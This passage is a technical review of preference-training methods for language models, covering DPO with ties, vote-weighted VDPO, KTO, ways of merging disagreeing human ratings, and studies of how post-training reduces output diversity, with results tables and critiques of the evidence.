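The loss is the negative log probability of the pair's label. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \ln 3$ and $\nu = 1$ so that two equally good responses tie half the time. For a tied pair, both losses are smallest at a margin of zero, so training pushes the odds between the two responses toward their starting value.

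The researchers tested the losses on translation and summarization. For Chinese-to-English translation, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as the nominal winner. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summarization, they took the pair for each prompt with the smallest margin under an earlier DPO model and treated it as the tie.

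Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO as wins made the models perform worse. When the pairs were added as ties, performance stayed about the same as with clear pairs alone, and the models moved less far from the starting model. This supports the explanation in the discussion of reward models that close pairs do harm mainly when one response is arbitrarily labeled the winner. But keeping ties didn't make the translations or summaries better than dropping them, which limits the case for keeping them.

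The held-out Chinese-to-English pairs show what each model learned about ties. All figures are for $\beta = 0.1$ and use the Rao–Kupper formula to determine whether a margin counts as a tie.

| Training | Clear pairs recognised | Tied pairs recognised | Standard deviation of margins on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 13.2 |
| DPO, ties entered as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 4.8 |
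| Rao–Kupper, ties entered as ties | 74.5% | 71.7% | 1.3 |

Dropping ties left the first model with strong and essentially arbitrary preferences between translations of nearly equal quality. Labelling the ties reduced the spread of the margins by a factor of ten, but a margin of 1.3 at this $\beta$ still multiplies the odds between two exact texts by more than 400,000. With a stronger penalty, $\beta = 1$, the spread for the Rao–Kupper model was 1.7, a factor of only about 5.5. The stronger penalty did far more than the tie labels to keep the odds of near-equal translations similar, but it also made the model worse at recognising ties.

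No person judged any of these pairs to be tied. The experiments measured quality and distance from the starting model, but not the variety of the outputs.

Mixed labels also remain a problem. If two of three raters call a tie and the third picks A, the Rao–Kupper loss is smallest at a margin of about 0.78. With $\beta = 0.1$, that margin multiplies the odds of A over B by about 2,500, even though most raters saw no difference.

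### Using the number of votes

Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, adjust the target for each pair according to how many people voted for each response. If the responses have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, the target probability is

$$p = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c},$$

where $c$ represents imaginary votes added to each side. With $c = 1$, a 101–9 vote gives 0.91, a 14–9 vote gives 0.60, and a 15–14 vote gives 0.52. Even a single vote gives two-thirds and not certainty. The DPO version, called VDPO, puts this target into the same vote-share loss that reward models can use, with the reward margin as the score gap, so every pair has a finite best margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best solution multiplies the odds by about 1.9 for the 15–14 vote and by 58 for the 14–9 vote. The method therefore protects the losing response only when the vote is very close.

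Cho and colleagues used the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains comments on Reddit posts and readers' votes on them. In one example, a baker asks why recipes contain so much sugar. A comment about balancing rich ingredients has 101 votes, while two from people who cut the sugar have 15 and 14. Ordinary DPO treats 15 votes against 14 the same as 101 against 9. Because readers can vote for as many comments as they like, the counts are in one way closer to acceptances than to forced choices, but they also depend on how many people saw each comment.

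An AI judge compared each tuned model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. A win rate below 50% means the training made the responses worse.

| Method | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit prompts | Pythia 2.8B, AlpacaFarm prompts | LLaMA 7B, Reddit prompts | LLaMA 7B, AlpacaFarm prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 52.9% | 55.9% | 42.1% | 32.7% |
| DPO, same 70% target for every pair | 50.6% | 49.6% | 48.4% | 52.1% |
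| VDPO | 53.4% | 57.1% | 51.8% | 55.4% |
| KTO | 47.0% | 51.1% | 45.5% | 37.3% |

Most of the gain of almost 23 points over DPO in the last column doesn't come from the votes. Giving every winner a target of 70%, regardless of the votes, recovers more than 19 of those points. Ordinary DPO had damaged this model, and any limit on the margin helped. For LLaMA, the votes seem to add about 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 2 on each win rate. For Pythia, VDPO and DPO perform practically the same on the Reddit prompts. Cho and colleagues report win rates, which don't show whether the VDPO model gave the less popular answers more often.

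### Good and bad labels for single responses

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no pairs. Each response has its own label, good or bad, which is the form that acceptance judgments already take. Let $s = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the score of a response, and let $z$ be a reference point based on how far the model as a whole has moved from the starting model. With equal weights, the losses are

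$$1-\sigma(s-z)\ \text{ for a good response,}\qquad 1-\sigma(z-s)\ \text{ for a bad one.}$$

Training raises the score of a good response above the reference point and lowers the score of a bad one below it. A developer can label both the card and the dinner as good without ranking one above the other.

The loss also handles disagreement differently from DPO. If a share $q$ of raters accept a response and the developer enters each judgment separately, the average loss is

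$$q + (1-2q)\,\sigma(s-z),$$

with $z$ held fixed, as it is during each update. When $q$ is above one half, the loss always falls as the score rises. In the cat example, training would therefore push the card and the dinner up and saying nothing down. The loss in effect takes a majority vote on each response separately, so it keeps the accepted alternatives that a single winner would discard. A developer can change the threshold by weighting the labels. If bad labels count three times as much as good ones, a response needs more than 75% acceptance.

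Some differences between accepted responses remain. When the dinner and the card have equal scores, the push on the dinner is only a third as strong, because one of the dinner's three labels is bad.

The mathematics implies this for acceptance data, but the results in the table above don't test it. KTO did worse than VDPO in all four comparisons, but the Reddit dataset has vote counts rather than accept-or-reject judgments. Getting fewer votes than another comment doesn't mean readers rejected it.

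### An experiment on handling disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) merged one set of human ratings in five ways and fine-tuned models on each version. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. A model without safety training had written the responses, so many were offensive. An average of 3.1 people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response items from 1 to 5 on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Their ratings differed on about 85% of the items.

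The researchers used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, treating the better-rated response as chosen. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1.

| How the ratings were merged | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a whole rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
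| Only items with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than a majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that removing it weakens alignment.

Differences in the amount of data could also explain these results. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 ratings, about three times as many as the 1,761 majority-vote labels, and the researchers do not report matching the sizes. Requiring full agreement probably leaves only about 260 items, which could explain the weak result in the last row.

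The amount of data can't be the whole reason the majority vote did badly, because averaging also leaves one label per item and worked almost as well as keeping all the ratings. A likelier reason is that three people with five options often give three different ratings. If they choose "disagree", "neutral" and "agree", the "majority" label is a random pick from the three, while the average is always "neutral". This would also explain why the majority vote was hardly better than using one rater. The result is good evidence against majority votes on a five-point scale with so few raters, but weaker evidence for preserving disagreement, because an average hides disagreement too.

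When the researchers in this experiment reduced the five-point ratings to two categories and removed the neutral ones, the toxicity reduction fell from 0.242 to 0.198. A yes-or-no judgment may therefore reduce performance somewhat, although dropping the neutral ratings again changed the amount of data. A single "acceptable" label can also hide conflicts between qualities. Of the responses rated emotionally aware, 20.8% were also rated toxic.

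Training on toxicity and emotional awareness together reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity alone (0.159 versus 0.243). Effects on general knowledge, measured with 1,000 questions from the MMLU benchmark, varied by model. Qwen3-14B gained 2.5 points with every rating kept and lost 3.6 with a majority vote. The respective changes for Llama-3-8B, −0.5 and +0.7, could be due to chance. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy hardly changed with every rating kept and fell by about 1 point with a majority vote, half of it due to Qwen3-14B.

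At least for toxicity, how the researchers merged the ratings had a larger effect than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower than those trained on men's, while models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority vote differed by 0.084.

These numbers don't measure whether the models kept more of the responses that people accept. One AI judge applied a single definition of toxicity to every model, and the models answered at temperature zero, which gives the same response to a prompt each time.

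### How similar a model's answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* measured variety directly by having each model answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times each, with settings that allow a lot of randomness. The researchers converted the responses to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averaged the similarity between all pairs of responses to the same prompt. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs from the whole collection had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

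The comparison with random pairs exaggerates the repetition, because responses to the same prompt share a topic and random pairs usually don't. According to the study, the random pairs are not a matched baseline. A better one would be 50 people's answers to the same prompt. Even so, when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the responses formed two visible clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around time as a weaver. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped somewhat, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

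Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. According to the study, the "exact causes" of this similarity between models "remain unclear" because companies don't disclose their training details, but they may include shared data or training on other models' outputs. The study doesn't show that preference labels cause either this similarity or one model's repetition.

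### Whether preference labels reduce variety

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) argued that standard alignment might make a model's spread of answers less like a population's. Later studies have tried to find the stage of training at which variety disappears.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could compare the variety of responses across training stages because the developers of the open model Olmo 3 released versions from every stage. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety as the average distance between the responses' embeddings. The first three columns of figures show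 the change at each stage as a share of the original model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

DPO accounts for about a third of the total loss of variety in Instruct but very little in Think, which had already lost most of its variety by imitating two other models. The researchers conclude that the stage at which variety is lost depends on the composition of the training data. But the two versions entered DPO from different starting points and used different pairs, so the table can't isolate the effect of the preference labels.

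*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026) cites a different result from Liu, who found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, the answers to 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, all had the same meaning, which may be right for a factual question. The paper also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a model's repeated use of lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A narrow set of examples can therefore cause repetition even without preference labels.

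Some loss of variety is also desirable. On a coding benchmark, Karouzos and colleagues found that 38% of the loss remained when they compared only correct answers, so most of the loss came from removing wrong answers. On an instruction-following test, 83% remained. In creative writing, the tuned models beat the original more than 97% of the time, but 16 of their stories contained the equivalent of 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9.

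The best argument that preference labels contribute to mode collapse is a 2025 finding by Zhang and others, cited by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, that annotators tend to prefer text that an untuned model finds likely, even when the responses are equally correct. Suppose this preference adds $a\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to each response's score, and let $\beta$ be the weight of the KL penalty. Optimal training then raises the starting odds between two equally good answers to the power $1 + a/\beta$. If $a$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, the odds are squared, so answers that start at three to one end up at nine to one.

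Raters' preference for familiar responses has more influence when they must pick one winner, because a rater who finds both responses acceptable still needs a way to choose, and familiarity is an easy one. If asked about each response separately, the rater could accept the unusual one too. Single-winner labels could plausibly make models more repetitive in this way, but the experiments here don't test that.

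Several newer methods try to preserve variety without changing the question raters answer. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which favours rare, high-quality responses when choosing training data, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on many valid outputs. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026) aims to match the full distribution of people's answers to each question.

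Skobelev and colleagues show that plain supervised fine-tuning on human answers can bring the variety of a model's responses close to that of people's. Before this training, for three of the four models tested on three large surveys, two responses from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough human answers to train on, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human solutions and became less so. The study tested only models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The surveys also recorded one choice per person for each question, so a model that matches the answers has learned how many people chose each option, not which options they would accept.

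None of the experiments above compares a model fine-tuned on accepted sets with one fine-tuned on single winners from the same raters. Ali and colleagues come closest, since they varied only how they merged the ratings, but they had no accept-or-reject judgments and did not measure variety. A direct comparison would use the same prompts, the same number of training examples and the same $\beta$ for both models. It would also need new raters to judge several samples from each model, because a count of different answers could rise just because a model wrote more responses that nobody accepts.
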